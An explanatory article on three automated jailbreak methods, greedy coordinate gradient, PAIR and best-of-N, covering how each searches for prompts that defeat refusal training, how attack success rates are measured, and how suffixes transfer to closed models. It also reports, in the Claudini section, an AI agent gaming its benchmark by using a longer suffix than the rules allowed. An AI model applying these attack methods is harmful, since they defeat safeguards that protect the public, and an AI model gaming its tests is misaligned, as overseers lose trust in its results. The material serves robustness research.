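# Greedy coordinate gradient, PAIR and best-of-N: three automated jailbreak attacks and how they measure the robustness of language models

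## What are these attacks, and what are they meant to measure?

Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement) and best-of-N are automated methods for finding jailbreaks in language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers train these models to refuse certain requests, such as a request for help making a weapon. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to comply anyway. To test how well a model resists jailbreaks, researchers run an attack on a fixed list of harmful requests and report the share on which it succeeds. GCG and PAIR date from 2023 and best-of-N from 2024. Newer models have since replaced the ones in the original papers, but researchers were still using GCG and PAIR as standard tests in 2026.

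### Tokens, probabilities and refusal

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words, fragments of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023), which introduced GCG, describes a model as a function from a sequence of tokens to a probability for each possible next token. To produce a reply, the software picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a longer stretch of text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given everything before it. If a model gives "I" a probability of 0.9 as the first token and "cannot" a probability of 0.8 after it, the probability that the reply begins "I cannot" is 0.72. If the software always takes the most probable token, the same prompt should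 give the same reply. More often it draws tokens at random according to their probabilities, so the same prompt can get a refusal on one attempt and an answer on another.

A model that has only learned to continue text from the web will answer many harmful requests. Developers therefore train it further, on examples of good replies and on human judgements of which reply is better. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) tested Llama-2-7B, a small model from Meta, on 330 harmful instructions. The version without safety training gave harmful replies to 68.6% of them, and the safety-trained version to none. Most of the difference lay in the first few tokens of the reply. The safety-trained version opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of cases, and when the researchers forced the version without safety training to open with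 "I apologize, but I cannot", its rate of harmful replies fell to 2.1%. When they instead supplied the first few tokens of a harmful answer, safety-trained models completed it more than half the time. These were small models of 2023 and 2024, and later training may affect more of the reply, but the finding helps to explain why an attack might target only the opening words.

Developers also now train models to respond safely in ways other than refusing. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI made this change with GPT-5, after training earlier models either to comply fully or to refuse outright. GPT-5's training reward multiplied a helpfulness score by a safety score, each between 0 and 1. An unsafe answer therefore earned nothing, however useful it was, but a general overview or a pointer to a safer alternative could still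 earn a high reward. Such a reply is neither a refusal nor a jailbreak, so anyone testing the model has to check what the reply contains.

People wrote the first jailbreaks by hand. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2023) recounts an early example in which users told ChatGPT that they were researchers who needed samples of what a model should not say. The user is the attacker in a jailbreak, whereas in prompt injection, a related attack, a third party attacks the user by planting instructions in a document or web page that the model reads on the user's behalf.

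### What the attacker can see

The search for a jailbreak depends on how much the attacker can see of the target model, the model under attack. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, separate three levels of access:

- White-box access means that the attacker has the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. The attacker can then compute gradients, which measure how much a small change in the input would raise or lower a chosen output. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model such as Llama or Qwen has this access.
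- Black-box access with probabilities means that the attacker can only send prompts, but gets back the scores the model gave to possible tokens. Two prompts may both meet with a refusal, and the scores will still show which of them came closer to an answer.
- Black-box access to text only leaves the attacker with the finished reply. Ordinary users of a commercial chatbot are in this position.

An attack that needs gradients can still be used against a closed model through transfer, in which the attacker finds a prompt on an open model and then tries it on the closed one. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) recommends testing a defence on the assumption that the attacker knows everything about how it works. A system that withstands white-box attackers will also withstand black-box ones, but the reverse is not necessarily true.

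### The three methods

The idea of searching for such inputs by computer comes from image recognition. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found that a network could misclassify a photograph after changes too small for a person to notice. In one set of altered pictures, the network labelled every one an ostrich. They named these inputs adversarial examples. On handwritten digits, random noise strong enough to make the images hardly readable still left a network correct 51% of the time, while much fainter optimised changes reduced its accuracy to zero. Many of the altered images also fooled other networks, and *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gave a fast way to make them. These methods work because a pixel can become slightly brighter or darker, in whichever direction the gradient indicates.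 Text is harder to attack this way because tokens are discrete. No token lies a hundredth of the way from "cat" to "dog", so the attacker must swap whole tokens, and the gradient is only a rough guide to what a swap will do. With a vocabulary of 30,000, there are more than 10^89 possible strings of 20 tokens, which is too many to try them all. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) found that altered images made every image-reading model they attacked produce toxic text in 100% of trials, while the better of two text attacks succeeded at most 8% of the time on Vicuna, an open chat model.

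GCG, published soon afterwards by Zou and colleagues, applies the gradient approach to tokens. It leaves the harmful request unchanged and appends a suffix, which is a string of extra tokens. The attack searches for a suffix that maximizes the probability that the reply opens by agreeing, on the assumption that a model that has begun to comply will continue. At each step it uses gradients to shortlist promising single-token swaps, runs the model on a sample of them, and keeps the best. After hundreds of steps, the suffix usually looks like gibberish.

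PAIR replaces the gradient with a second language model. Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, taking inspiration from social engineering, which means talking people into giving away what they should not. An attacker model writes a prompt, the target model replies, and a judge checks whether the reply counts as a jailbreak. If it does not, the attacker model uses the prompt, the reply and the verdict to write a new prompt. Several of these conversations, called streams, can run in parallel. The resulting prompts are ordinary readable prose.

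Best-of-N uses no such strategy. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) sent the same harmful request repeatedly, each time with new random changes, such as odd capitalisation, that left its meaning readable. They call these changes augmentations. The attack stops when a reply counts as harmful or after N attempts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, gave harmful answers to 0.6% of 159 requests when the researchers sent each one once, unaltered, and to 78% when they tried up to 10,000 altered versions of each. The same procedure works on spoken requests and pictures of text, with changes suited to sound or image.

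| Method | Access it needs | What it changes in the prompt | Feedback it uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | White-box | Adds a suffix; the request stays as written | Gradients, and the probability of an agreeable opening |
| PAIR | Black-box, text only | Rewrites the whole request in readable prose | The target's reply and the judge's verdict |
| Best-of-N | Black-box, text only | Alters the form of the request at random | The judge's verdict, used only to decide when to stop |

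GCG needs access to the model's weights, so it is the only one of the three attacks that cannot run directly on a closed commercial model. PAIR and best-of-N need neither the weights nor the model's output probabilities.

### Attack success rate

To measure robustness with an attack, researchers first choose a list of behaviours, which are harmful requests that serve as test items, such as "write instructions for [forbidden activity]". They also need a judge, which Chao and colleagues define as a function that takes a prompt and a reply and returns 1 for a jailbreak and 0 otherwise. In practice, the judge may be a list of refusal phrases, a trained classifier, another language model or a person. Finally, researchers set a query budget, which is the number of calls the attacker may make to the target model for each behaviour. In the 2024 revision of their paper, Chao and colleagues allowed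 PAIR at most 90 calls, from 30 streams of three attempts each.

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of behaviours for which the attack obtains at least one reply that the judge counts as harmful. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, stress that it is a fraction of requests and not of replies. With the number of attempts written into the name, it becomes:

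ASR@N = (behaviours with at least one success in the first N attempts) ÷ (all behaviours on the list)

Suppose an attacker has up to five attempts at each of ten behaviours and moves on after a success. The attack succeeds on two behaviours at the first attempt, three at the third and one at the fifth, and fails on the other four. The same run then gives an ASR@1 of 20%, an ASR@3 of 50% and an ASR@5 of 60%, while 17% of the target model's replies (six of 36) are harmful.

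Published studies do not always use the same version of the attack success rate. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) lists two others besides ASR@N: the average success rate over all attempts, and a rate that counts a request as broken if any of several attacks breaks it. Suppose a second attack on the invented list succeeds on four behaviours, including two that the first attack missed. The combined rate is then 80%, although neither attack exceeds 60% alone.

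Even with the version settled, the figure doesn't show how hard the attacker had to work. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) imagine two models, one that complies at once and another that resists nine attempts and complies on the tenth. With a budget of ten attempts, the figure is 100% for both.

Comparisons between studies need even more care. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) discusses a case in which one attack scores 65% and another 40% on the same system. The first attack clearly scored higher in those two runs, but to conclude that it is better in general, researchers must treat each figure as an estimate of an underlying probability of success. That probability has a meaning only once they have specified what counts as harmful, what range of requests the list represents and what the attacker may do. If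 one attack had a single try per request and the other had fifty, the two figures estimate different things, like a two-year survival rate under one drug and a three-year rate under another, and a larger sample would not make them comparable.

### Why a failed attack proves little

A successful attack is stronger evidence than a failed one. If the judge correctly labels a reply harmful, then at least one prompt gets the model to help with that behaviour. If an attack fails, such a prompt may still exist. An ASR is therefore a lower limit on the share of behaviours that some attack could break, and the remaining share is an upper limit on robustness. In the invented test, at most 40% of the behaviours are safe after the first attack, and the second lowers that limit to 20%. Further attacks can lower it again but can't raise it.

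Carlini, Athalye and colleagues call robustness a "negative goal", since the defender has to show that no attack works. Random testing is poorly suited to this. By their calculation, a million random trials of a system that fails once in a billion have just under a 0.1% chance of catching a failure. A deliberate search does better, but its result depends on the quality of the search. In 2023, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues found a way to check that quality. Existing text attacks had mostly failed against Vicuna, which could have meant either that the model was robust or that the attacks were weak. To find out how good the attacks were, the researchers built harmless test cases on GPT-2, an older and easier model. Each case was known to have a solution, because a brute-force search had already found an input that produced the required output. The better attack solved 11.1% of the cases, and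 30.6% when it could alter ten times as many tokens. The researchers conjectured that an improved text attack would break safety-trained models. GCG appeared the next month and drew harmful replies from Vicuna on 99 of 100 behaviours.

Much the same has happened with defences. Nasr and colleagues tested twelve published defences, and attacks had near-zero success rates against most of them in the original evaluations. Those evaluations used static attacks, fixed before the defence was known, or general-purpose searches with little computing power. Adaptive attacks, which the researchers adjusted to each defence, had success rates above 90% against most of the twelve. Even a wide selection of attacks can miss a weak spot if most of them work in similar ways. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) reports results for 30 attacks on GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The average success rate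 was 9.13% and half of the attacks never succeeded, but one reached 82%.

How useful a low success rate is depends partly on what the tester wants to know. Nasr and colleagues want to know whether a defence can be broken at all, so they give the attacker ample computing power. They think a defence that can be broken with a day's computation on a cluster of graphics processors should not be considered secure in the way cryptography is. Ehghaghi and colleagues argue that real attackers have limited means, and that making an attack expensive can protect a model about as well as making it fail. A success rate of 5% after 90 queries is useful to them if the cost of those queries is recorded, because it measures how often an attacker who stops at that point would succeed. They can infer very little from it about an attacker who would switch to another method.

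## How does greedy coordinate gradient find a suffix, and does it work on other models?

GCG treats finding a jailbreak as a minimisation problem. The attack needs a number that falls as the target model comes closer to complying, and a quick way to find token swaps that lower it. Zou and colleagues took most of both parts from earlier work and attributed the attack's success to how they combined them.

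### The loss

Researchers call such a number a loss. In GCG, it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reply opens with a chosen target phrase, typically "Sure, here is" followed by a restatement of the request:

loss = −log p(target phrase | request + suffix)

The probability of a phrase is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the loss is a sum with one term for each token. If the target phrase has three tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the phrase has a probability of 0.36 and a loss of about 1.02, using natural logarithms. A phrase the model was certain to produce would have a loss of zero. The model computes these probabilities from the whole conversation, including the developer's standing instructions and the markers that separate speakers' turns, but the attack changes only the suffix.

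Zou and colleagues targeted the opening of a reply instead of a complete harmful answer for two reasons. A request has many possible answers, and the one the attacker writes out may be unlikely for that model. A complete answer also fits only one request, while the researchers wanted suffixes that would work on many. They relied on the model to continue once it had begun by agreeing.

The target phrase has to restate the request after "Sure", so that the model agrees to that particular request. If the target were only "Sure", a suffix with an instruction to forget the request and tell a joke would make it a likely first word without producing anything harmful.

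### One step of the search

The suffix starts as filler, such as a row of 20 exclamation marks, and each step replaces one token. Ideally the attack would try every possible replacement and keep the best. With 20 positions and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, however, that means running the model on 640,000 prompts per step. GCG tests 512 of them, which it chooses as follows:

1. It computes a gradient. At its input, the model represents each token as a list of 32,000 numbers, with a one in that token's place and zeros everywhere else (a "one-hot" vector). The attack treats these numbers as if they could take fractional values, and works out how the loss would respond to a small change in each. A single backward pass through the model gives an estimate for all 640,000 swaps.
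2. At each position, it keeps the *k* tokens with the most negative gradients. Zou and colleagues set *k* to 256, which leaves 5,120 swaps.
3. It draws a batch of 512 at random, each time picking a position and then a token from that position's shortlist.
4. It runs the model on all 512 altered prompts and computes the exact loss of each.
5. It adopts the candidate with the lowest loss and starts again.

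To find one suffix, Zou and colleagues ran 500 steps and tested about 256,000 prompts. The attack is called greedy because it takes the best available swap at each step without looking ahead. "Coordinate" refers to one position in the suffix.

An invented example shows why the exact test matters. Suppose the request is "Write a poem about tea", the target phrase is "Sure, here is a poem about tea", and the suffix so far is "lamp river seven". The current loss is 2.30, which means the target phrase has a probability of 10%. The shortlist has six replacements, two for each position, and the attack draws four of them to test.

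| Swap | Change in loss estimated from the gradient | Exact loss after the swap | Probability of the target phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| lamp → cloud | −1.9 | 2.41 | 9% |
| river → paper | −1.2 | 1.90 | 15% |
| seven → green | −0.8 | 1.61 | 20% |
| lamp → north | −0.6 | 2.21 | 11% |

The swap ranked first by the gradient, "cloud", would raise the loss slightly. The best swap tested was ranked third, and GCG adopts it, so the suffix becomes "lamp river green". GCG left two shortlisted swaps untested, and either might have been better. GCG adopts the best candidate it tests even if all of them are worse than the current suffix, so the loss can rise from one step to the next.

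The ranking goes wrong because the attack uses the effect of a very small change to predict the effect of replacing a whole token. In attacks on text-retrieval systems, *Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent* (2024) found that the gradient ranked the best swap first only 9% of the time and in the top ten 58% of the time. *ADAPT* (2026), which uses a similar search to find text that activates particular features inside a model, found successful swaps spread almost evenly across the gradient's ranking, with somewhat more at the top. The gradient is still better than random choice. In *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025), Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues replaced GCG's shortlist with random swaps, and the attack did worse under every method of choosing among the candidates.

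GCG's predecessors used the same gradient. HotFlip, from 2017, simply used the replacement ranked highest by the gradient. AutoPrompt, from 2020, computed the exact loss for a batch of candidates, as GCG does, but chose one position before each step and tested replacements only there. In the example above, it might have chosen the first position and used all four tests on replacements for "lamp". GCG's only change from AutoPrompt was to spread the same number of tests across all positions.

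### Success on the model under attack

That change made a large difference on the hardest test in the 2023 paper, in which the attack had to make a model output an exact harmful string. The strings averaged 16 tokens and came from AdvBench, a benchmark that Zou and colleagues compiled. GCG succeeded on 88% of them with Vicuna-7B and 57% with Llama-2-7B. AutoPrompt, which tried the same number of candidates per step, succeeded on 25% and 3%. PEZ and GBDA, which optimise continuous stand-ins for tokens, never produced an exact match.

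GCG's lead over AutoPrompt was smaller when any reasonable attempt to carry out a harmful request counted as a success. With a separate suffix for each behaviour, GCG succeeded on 99% of behaviours with Vicuna and 56% with Llama-2, compared with 95% and 45% for AutoPrompt.

Later papers report different success rates for the same attack. Geisler and colleagues got 86% on a newer version of Vicuna-7B and 32% on Llama-2-7B. Chao and colleagues got 56% on Vicuna-13B and 2% on Llama-2-7B. All three teams ran 500 steps with 512 candidates per step, but they used different lists of behaviours and different judges. Chao and colleagues chose their judge because it rarely mistakes a harmless reply for a jailbreak.

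### Rewarding harmful replies instead of agreeable openings

A low loss doesn't guarantee a harmful answer. Geisler and colleagues describe a case where GCG found a suffix that gave the target phrase a probability above 60% on Gemma 1.1 7B, an open model from Google, but the model began with the phrase and then completed the reply harmlessly. The fixed phrase may also be an unnatural way for a particular model to begin, in which case the attack has to force wording that a harmful answer doesn't need.

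They therefore kept GCG's search and replaced its loss with an objective that depends on what the reply contains. The new search tries to maximise

E[judge's harmfulness score for the reply],

which is the average score, between 0 and 1, over all the replies the model might give to the prompt. If the judge's scores are accurate probabilities, this average is the chance that the prompt gets a harmful reply. No attacker can score every possible reply, so the method estimates the average at each step from a sample of up to four. One is based on the old target phrase, one is a random reply, and one comes from always taking the most probable token. Once the model has produced a harmful reply during the attack, the sample also includes the most likely reply of that kind.

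The method weights each reply by its score minus the average score of the others. If three replies score 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1, their weights are 0.75, −0.30 and −0.45. The search then favours swaps that make the first reply more likely and the other two less likely. This is a version of REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement learning technique that normally adjusts a model's parameters to earn a higher reward, but here only the prompt changes.

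On 200 behaviours from the HarmBench benchmark, the new objective raised GCG's success rate from 35% to 73% on Llama 3 8B and from 32% to 56% on Llama-2-7B. The gain was proportionally larger on a version of Llama 3 protected by circuit breakers, a defence that trains a model to disrupt its own processing when it starts to produce harmful content. There, the success rate rose from 2% to 23%. The 50% reported in the paper's abstract covers only behaviours on which the researchers had already jailbroken the unprotected model, and the attack could start from the harmful replies they had obtained.

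The same judge guided the attack and scored the results, so some of the gain could come from replies that exploit the judge's mistakes, but Geisler and colleagues saw no systematic problem in a random sample of successes. Even with this weakness, the comparison shows that ordinary GCG had made the circuit breakers look much stronger than they were.

When the attack proposed swaps at random but used the new objective to choose among them, it still beat ordinary GCG by a wide margin. This suggests that on Llama 3 8B, the improvement came more from how the attack chose among candidates than from how it found them.

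### Faster and better searches

By 2026, GCG had more than 30 descendants. Most keep the affirmative target and alter one part of the search.

*Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) aims to reduce the computation in the first step by predicting the gradient instead of running a backward pass. The prediction need not be exact, because the attack still computes the true loss of each candidate before adopting one.

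*TAO-Attack* (2026) changes how candidate swaps are ranked. A model represents each token as a point in a high-dimensional space, and the gradient-based estimate of a swap's effect on the loss depends on both the direction and length of the jump from the old token to the new one. A distant token can therefore rank highly even if the jump is poorly aligned with the direction that lowers the loss. TAO-Attack scores the direction separately.

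*Greedy Coordinate Diffusion* (2026) replaces the gradient shortlist with proposals from a diffusion language model, which generates text by filling in missing tokens. The aim is a readable prompt that filters for unnatural text are less likely to catch. *Beyond Suffixes* (2026) compares placing the optimised tokens before and after the request, and *SlotGCG* (2026) looks for positions within the prompt where the model is most vulnerable.

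In *Claudini* (2026), researchers gave an AI agent running Claude Opus 4.6, a model from Anthropic, the code and results of 33 published attacks and asked it to write a better algorithm, test it and repeat. Two runs targeted GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open model from OpenAI that labels messages as safe or unsafe. An attack succeeded if its suffix made the model label a harmful request as safe. The agent developed its algorithms using a single harmful request. On 40 requests it had not seen, the best algorithms from the two runs succeeded 75% and 80% of the time, compared with 47.5% for the best published method.

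In a separate run, the agent's algorithm had to find 15 tokens that made a small model output ten random tokens, a task with no harmful content. Random sequences have no meaning to exploit, so success depends on the quality of the search. The researchers then used the best resulting algorithm for prompt injection against Meta-SecAlign-70B, which Meta had trained to resist such attacks. It made the model output a chosen word in all 50 test cases. The best published method succeeded in 82% of cases, even after automated tuning of its settings.

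The agents produced little that was fundamentally new. They mostly combined parts of published methods and adjusted the settings, and their new ideas were mainly ways of escaping when the search got stuck. Given only GCG, Opus 4.6 reached a best loss of 2.12 on the random-token task, compared with 0.12 when given the full library. The winning algorithm on that task built on a rival approach rather than directly refining GCG. This approach searches through blends of tokens and gradually sharpens them into single ones.

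In one run against the safeguard model, the agent stopped finding real improvements and began to game the test, for example by using a longer suffix than the rules allowed. These tricks lowered the loss on the development request but didn't help on unseen ones. The researchers checked every algorithm on held-out targets under a fixed computing budget, so the main results don't depend on the tricks.

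Ordinary tuning was also surprisingly effective. On the random-token task, an automated search over settings cut the strongest published method's loss from 3.78 to 1.70. Many robustness tests run GCG with its default settings, and the results in *Claudini* give good reason to think that these tests underestimate what a white-box attacker could do. The researchers propose that any new defence should have to withstand attacks designed by AI agents before anyone accepts claims about its robustness.

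### One suffix for many requests

Besides suffixes for single requests, Zou and colleagues looked for universal suffixes, which work on many requests. The search is the same, except that it adds up the gradients and losses for several requests, each with its own target phrase, and adopts the swap that gives the lowest total loss. It starts with one request and adds the next only when the suffix works on all the earlier ones, which the researchers found more effective than starting with all the requests at once.

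"Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models" trained one suffix on 25 behaviours and tested it on 100 others. On Vicuna-7B the suffix succeeded on all 25 training behaviours and 98% of the new ones. On Llama-2-7B it succeeded on 88% and 84% respectively, well above the 56% that GCG reached with a separate suffix for each behaviour. AutoPrompt's universal suffix matched GCG's on Vicuna but succeeded on only 35% of the new behaviours with Llama-2.

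A suffix can be partly universal without being trained for it. In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) used GCG to produce 1,200 suffixes for Gemma 2 2B, each for a single behaviour, and tried them on 741 harmful instructions. Most worked on more than 2% of the instructions, and the strongest on 20% to 60%.

To find out why, the researchers traced how information moves through the model. A chat program inserts a few formatting tokens between the user's message and the reply, and the model uses attention to carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. When the researchers blocked attention from the suffix to these formatting tokens, almost every jailbreak failed. With most suffixes, blocking it made the majority of jailbreaks fail even when the researchers had already written an agreeable opening into the reply, so the suffix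 must do more than produce the word "Sure". They also took the attention output at the formatting tokens from a successful jailbreak and inserted it into a failed one with the same request, which made most of the failed attempts succeed.

Successful suffixes supplied most of the information reaching the last formatting token, while the harmful request contributed very little. GCG suffixes had at least one and a half times the influence of the other kinds of added text tested, including a handwritten jailbreak, and the effect tended to be stronger for more universal suffixes. When Ben-Tov and colleagues rewarded this effect during the search, suffixes became up to five times more universal in some cases. Suppressing it inside the model at least halved the attack's success, with little damage to ordinary performance.

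Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, approached the question through the "refusal direction". To find it, researchers average a model's internal activations over a set of harmful prompts, do the same for harmless prompts, and subtract the second average from the first. Earlier work had shown that adding this direction to the activations makes a model refuse harmless requests, and that removing it makes refusals of harmful ones less common. For a given prompt and suffix, Ball and colleagues define the suffix's push as

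push = (activation without suffix) · v − (activation with suffix) · v,

where v is the refusal direction and the dot product measures how far an activation points along it. If the product is 6 for the bare request and 2 with the suffix attached, the push is 4.

They generated 100 suffixes for each of 100 harmful requests on each of four small open models, and tested every suffix on the other 99 requests. A suffix was more likely to work on a new request if its push was strong and if the request pointed less strongly along the refusal direction before the suffix was added. Similarity of meaning between the old and new requests explained less than 5% of the variation in success on each model. Some suffixes failed on the request they were made for but worked on others. A universal suffix therefore seems to act mainly on the model's tendency to refuse, and much less on anything specific to the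 request.

### Transfer to closed models

If a suffix works by weakening refusal in general, it might also work on a model that the attacker can't inspect. Zou and colleagues tested this in 2023 with three universal suffixes. They optimised two on Vicuna models and one on Vicuna and Guanaco, another open model. They then tried them on five commercial models, using 388 behaviours. The table gives the percentage of behaviours on which each version of the attack succeeded.

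| Prompt | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 1.8 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Request with "Sure, here's" | 5.7 | 13.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Better of the two Vicuna suffixes | 34.3 | 34.5 | 2.6 | 0.0 | 31.7 |
| Vicuna and Guanaco suffix | 47.4 | 29.1 | 37.6 | 1.8 | 36.1 |
| All three suffixes joined together | 79.6 | 24.2 | 38.4 | 1.3 | 14.4 |
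| Any of these four suffixes | 86.6 | 46.9 | 47.9 | 2.1 | 66.0 |

The last row contains the paper's best-known results, which make the attack look somewhat stronger because they allow four attempts at each behaviour. For PaLM-2, a Google model, the researchers also checked eight replies to each prompt and counted a success if any of them was harmful. No single suffix succeeded more than 38.4% of the time on any model except GPT-3.5. Joining the suffixes greatly raised the success rate on GPT-3.5 but lowered it on GPT-4, which more often failed to interpret the long prompt and replied with a request for clarification.

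The strong results on GPT-3.5 may also be partly due to Vicuna's training, as Zou and colleagues suggested. Vicuna's developers trained it on users' conversations with ChatGPT, so it is partly a copy of the model under attack. Earlier research on image models had shown that attacks transfer better between a model and its copies than between unrelated models. Zou and colleagues also warned that a separate filter on incoming messages might partly explain the low figure for Claude 2.

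A longer search did not always give a suffix that transferred better. In the run on Vicuna and Guanaco, success on closed models rose during the first half of the 500 steps, as the loss fell steeply. In the second half, the loss levelled off and success began to decline, probably because the suffix was becoming too closely fitted to the models used in the search. An attacker who wants transfer may do better to stop early, but can't tell when to stop from the loss alone.

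Chao and colleagues tested whether GCG suffixes and PAIR's readable prompts that had worked on Vicuna also worked on other models, including newer versions of OpenAI's. GCG did slightly better on GPT-3.5 (57% to PAIR's 52%), but PAIR did far better on GPT-4 (27% to 4%) and Google's Gemini Pro (25% to 4%). Neither exceeded 1% on Llama-2, Claude 1 or Claude 2. The researchers attribute PAIR's advantage to its ordinary language, which different models are likely to interpret similarly. GCG's drop on GPT-4 since the original paper is harder to interpret, because OpenAI had seen the first results before publication and had since updated the model, but Chao and colleagues also used a different judge and optimised each suffix for a single behaviour.

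Suffixes can also transfer better in one direction than the other. Ball and colleagues found that suffixes optimised on Llama 3.2 1B, which was relatively hard to jailbreak, worked better on the more vulnerable Qwen 2.5 3B than Qwen's suffixes did on Llama. An evaluator who optimises suffixes on an easily jailbroken open model may therefore be testing a better-defended model with weak attacks.

By 2026, researchers doubted that GCG suffixes transfer reliably. *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (2026) describes low transferability as a general weakness of gradient-based attacks, citing Meade and colleagues (2025). *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) measured transfer to more recent models, using GCG for prompt injection. The researchers optimised suffixes on Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba,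 and considered only cases in which the attack had worked on that model. The suffixes succeeded about 25% to 36% of the time on most other Qwen models, and slightly less often on a very large one that reasons before it answers. They succeeded less than 2% of the time on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, universal suffixes succeeded 7.7% of the time and the others 1.9%.

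Prompt injection is a different task from getting a model to answer a harmful request, so these percentages are not directly comparable with those from 2023. But they suggest that suffixes found on a small open model now rarely work against the major closed ones. They don't show how well the closed models would resist GCG run directly on their weights, which only their developers, or people they give access to, can test.

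## How does PAIR use one language model to attack another?

PAIR uses a second language model to choose changes to a prompt, whereas GCG uses gradients. PAIR's results therefore depend partly on which model is used as the attacker.

### The loop

Chao and colleagues first give the attacker model instructions that include the behaviour to elicit and an ideal opening for the reply, much like GCG's target phrase. In each round, the attacker model writes a prompt, the target model replies and the judge scores the result 0 or 1. A score of 1 ends the search. After a 0, the software adds the prompt, reply and score to the attacker model's conversation and starts the next round.

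The attacker model can therefore draw on everything it has tried so far. The target model receives each prompt as the first message of a new conversation, so it can't take the earlier attempts into account. A successful prompt also needs no earlier messages to work, so anyone can copy and reuse it.

The researchers set the target model to choose the most probable token every time, so sending it the same prompt twice would have produced the same response. All the variety came from the attacker model, which sampled its tokens at random when writing prompts.

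The attacker model must accompany each new prompt with a few sentences on why the last reply fell short and what to change. This is a form of chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. The instructions also assign one of three styles of persuasion. Role-playing sets the request inside a fiction, logical appeal argues that answering is reasonable, and authority endorsement cites a respected source to support the request. Each set of instructions includes examples with explanations of why they might work.

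Suppose a developer has trained a chatbot to refuse to give out pancake recipes, and the attacker model has the role-playing instructions.

1. The first prompt asks the chatbot to continue a scene in which a cook teaches an apprentice to make pancakes. The chatbot replies that it can't give the recipe, even in a story. The score is 0.
2. The self-assessment blames the refusal on how openly the scene asked for a recipe. The new prompt describes a busy kitchen and mentions the pancakes in passing. The chatbot continues the story but never says what goes into the batter. The score is 0 again.
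3. The self-assessment notes that the chatbot accepted the fiction but left out the recipe. The third prompt keeps the kitchen and asks what the cook tells the apprentice. The reply lists ingredients and quantities, the score is 1, and the search ends.

The second attempt came closer than the first but got the same score, so the attacker model could detect the improvement only by reading the reply.

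### Breadth and depth

PAIR runs several of these conversations, or streams, in parallel, and the most it can spend on a behaviour is

calls to the target model = number of streams × rounds per stream.

Chao and colleagues spread the three styles across 30 streams of three rounds each. The same 90 calls could be split into nine streams of ten rounds, which would allow more revision but fewer fresh starts.

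They chose breadth after testing streams of up to 12 rounds, in which Mixtral 8x7B, an open model from the French company Mistral, attacked Vicuna. Jailbreaks were most likely in the first or second round, and each further round added less. In streams of more than 50 rounds, the attacker model got stuck repeating itself and performance dropped.

If most jailbreaks come that early, much of PAIR's success must come from trying many different openings, and less from the "iterative refinement" in its name. In that respect, it resembles best-of-N, except that a language model writes the different prompts instead of random changes producing them. But revision may still help. A stream stops when it succeeds, so the later rounds contain only attempts that have already failed at least twice, and their success rate could fall even if every revision improved the prompt. Vicuna was also an easy target,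 and the researchers did not report the same test on a harder one.

Later work suggests that additional rounds help more when the attacker gets better feedback. *Adversarial Reasoning at Jailbreaking Time* (2025) describes an attack that compares several prompts by their loss and turns the comparison into written advice for the attacker model. This attack found more jailbreaks in later rounds than previous methods had. When the researchers reversed the ranking, the advice also reversed and the success rate fell, so the attacker model was using the advice. But computing the loss requires token probabilities, which PAIR doesn't need.

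The judge could also give more detailed feedback than yes or no. The attack in *Diagnose Before You Refine* (2026) scores each reply on several dimensions and uses the scores to decide whether to revise a prompt or switch strategy. It beat existing attacks, especially when few queries were allowed. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) ran PAIR with two small attacker models and swapped the judge that guided them. More capable judges were better at picking out the most promising prompt, but the share of behaviours that at least one of 25 prompts elicited hardly changed. The two findings are compatible because Panfilov and colleagues changed how accurate the judge was, while the 2026 attack changed what the feedback contained and how the search used it.

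### Which parts of PAIR matter?

Chao and colleagues removed or replaced parts of PAIR in turn, always with Vicuna as the target. When they varied the attacker model, PAIR succeeded on 88% of behaviours with Mixtral, 78% with Vicuna itself and 69% with GPT-3.5. Successful attacks took an average of 10 calls to the target with Mixtral, 20 with Vicuna and 29 with GPT-3.5.

GPT-3.5 was probably the largest of the three, so its last place surprised the researchers. They suggest two causes. First, OpenAI had trained it to refuse harmful requests, which include requests to write jailbreaks. Second, the researchers could write the first few characters of each output for the open models, which kept them to the required format, but OpenAI's interface didn't allow this.

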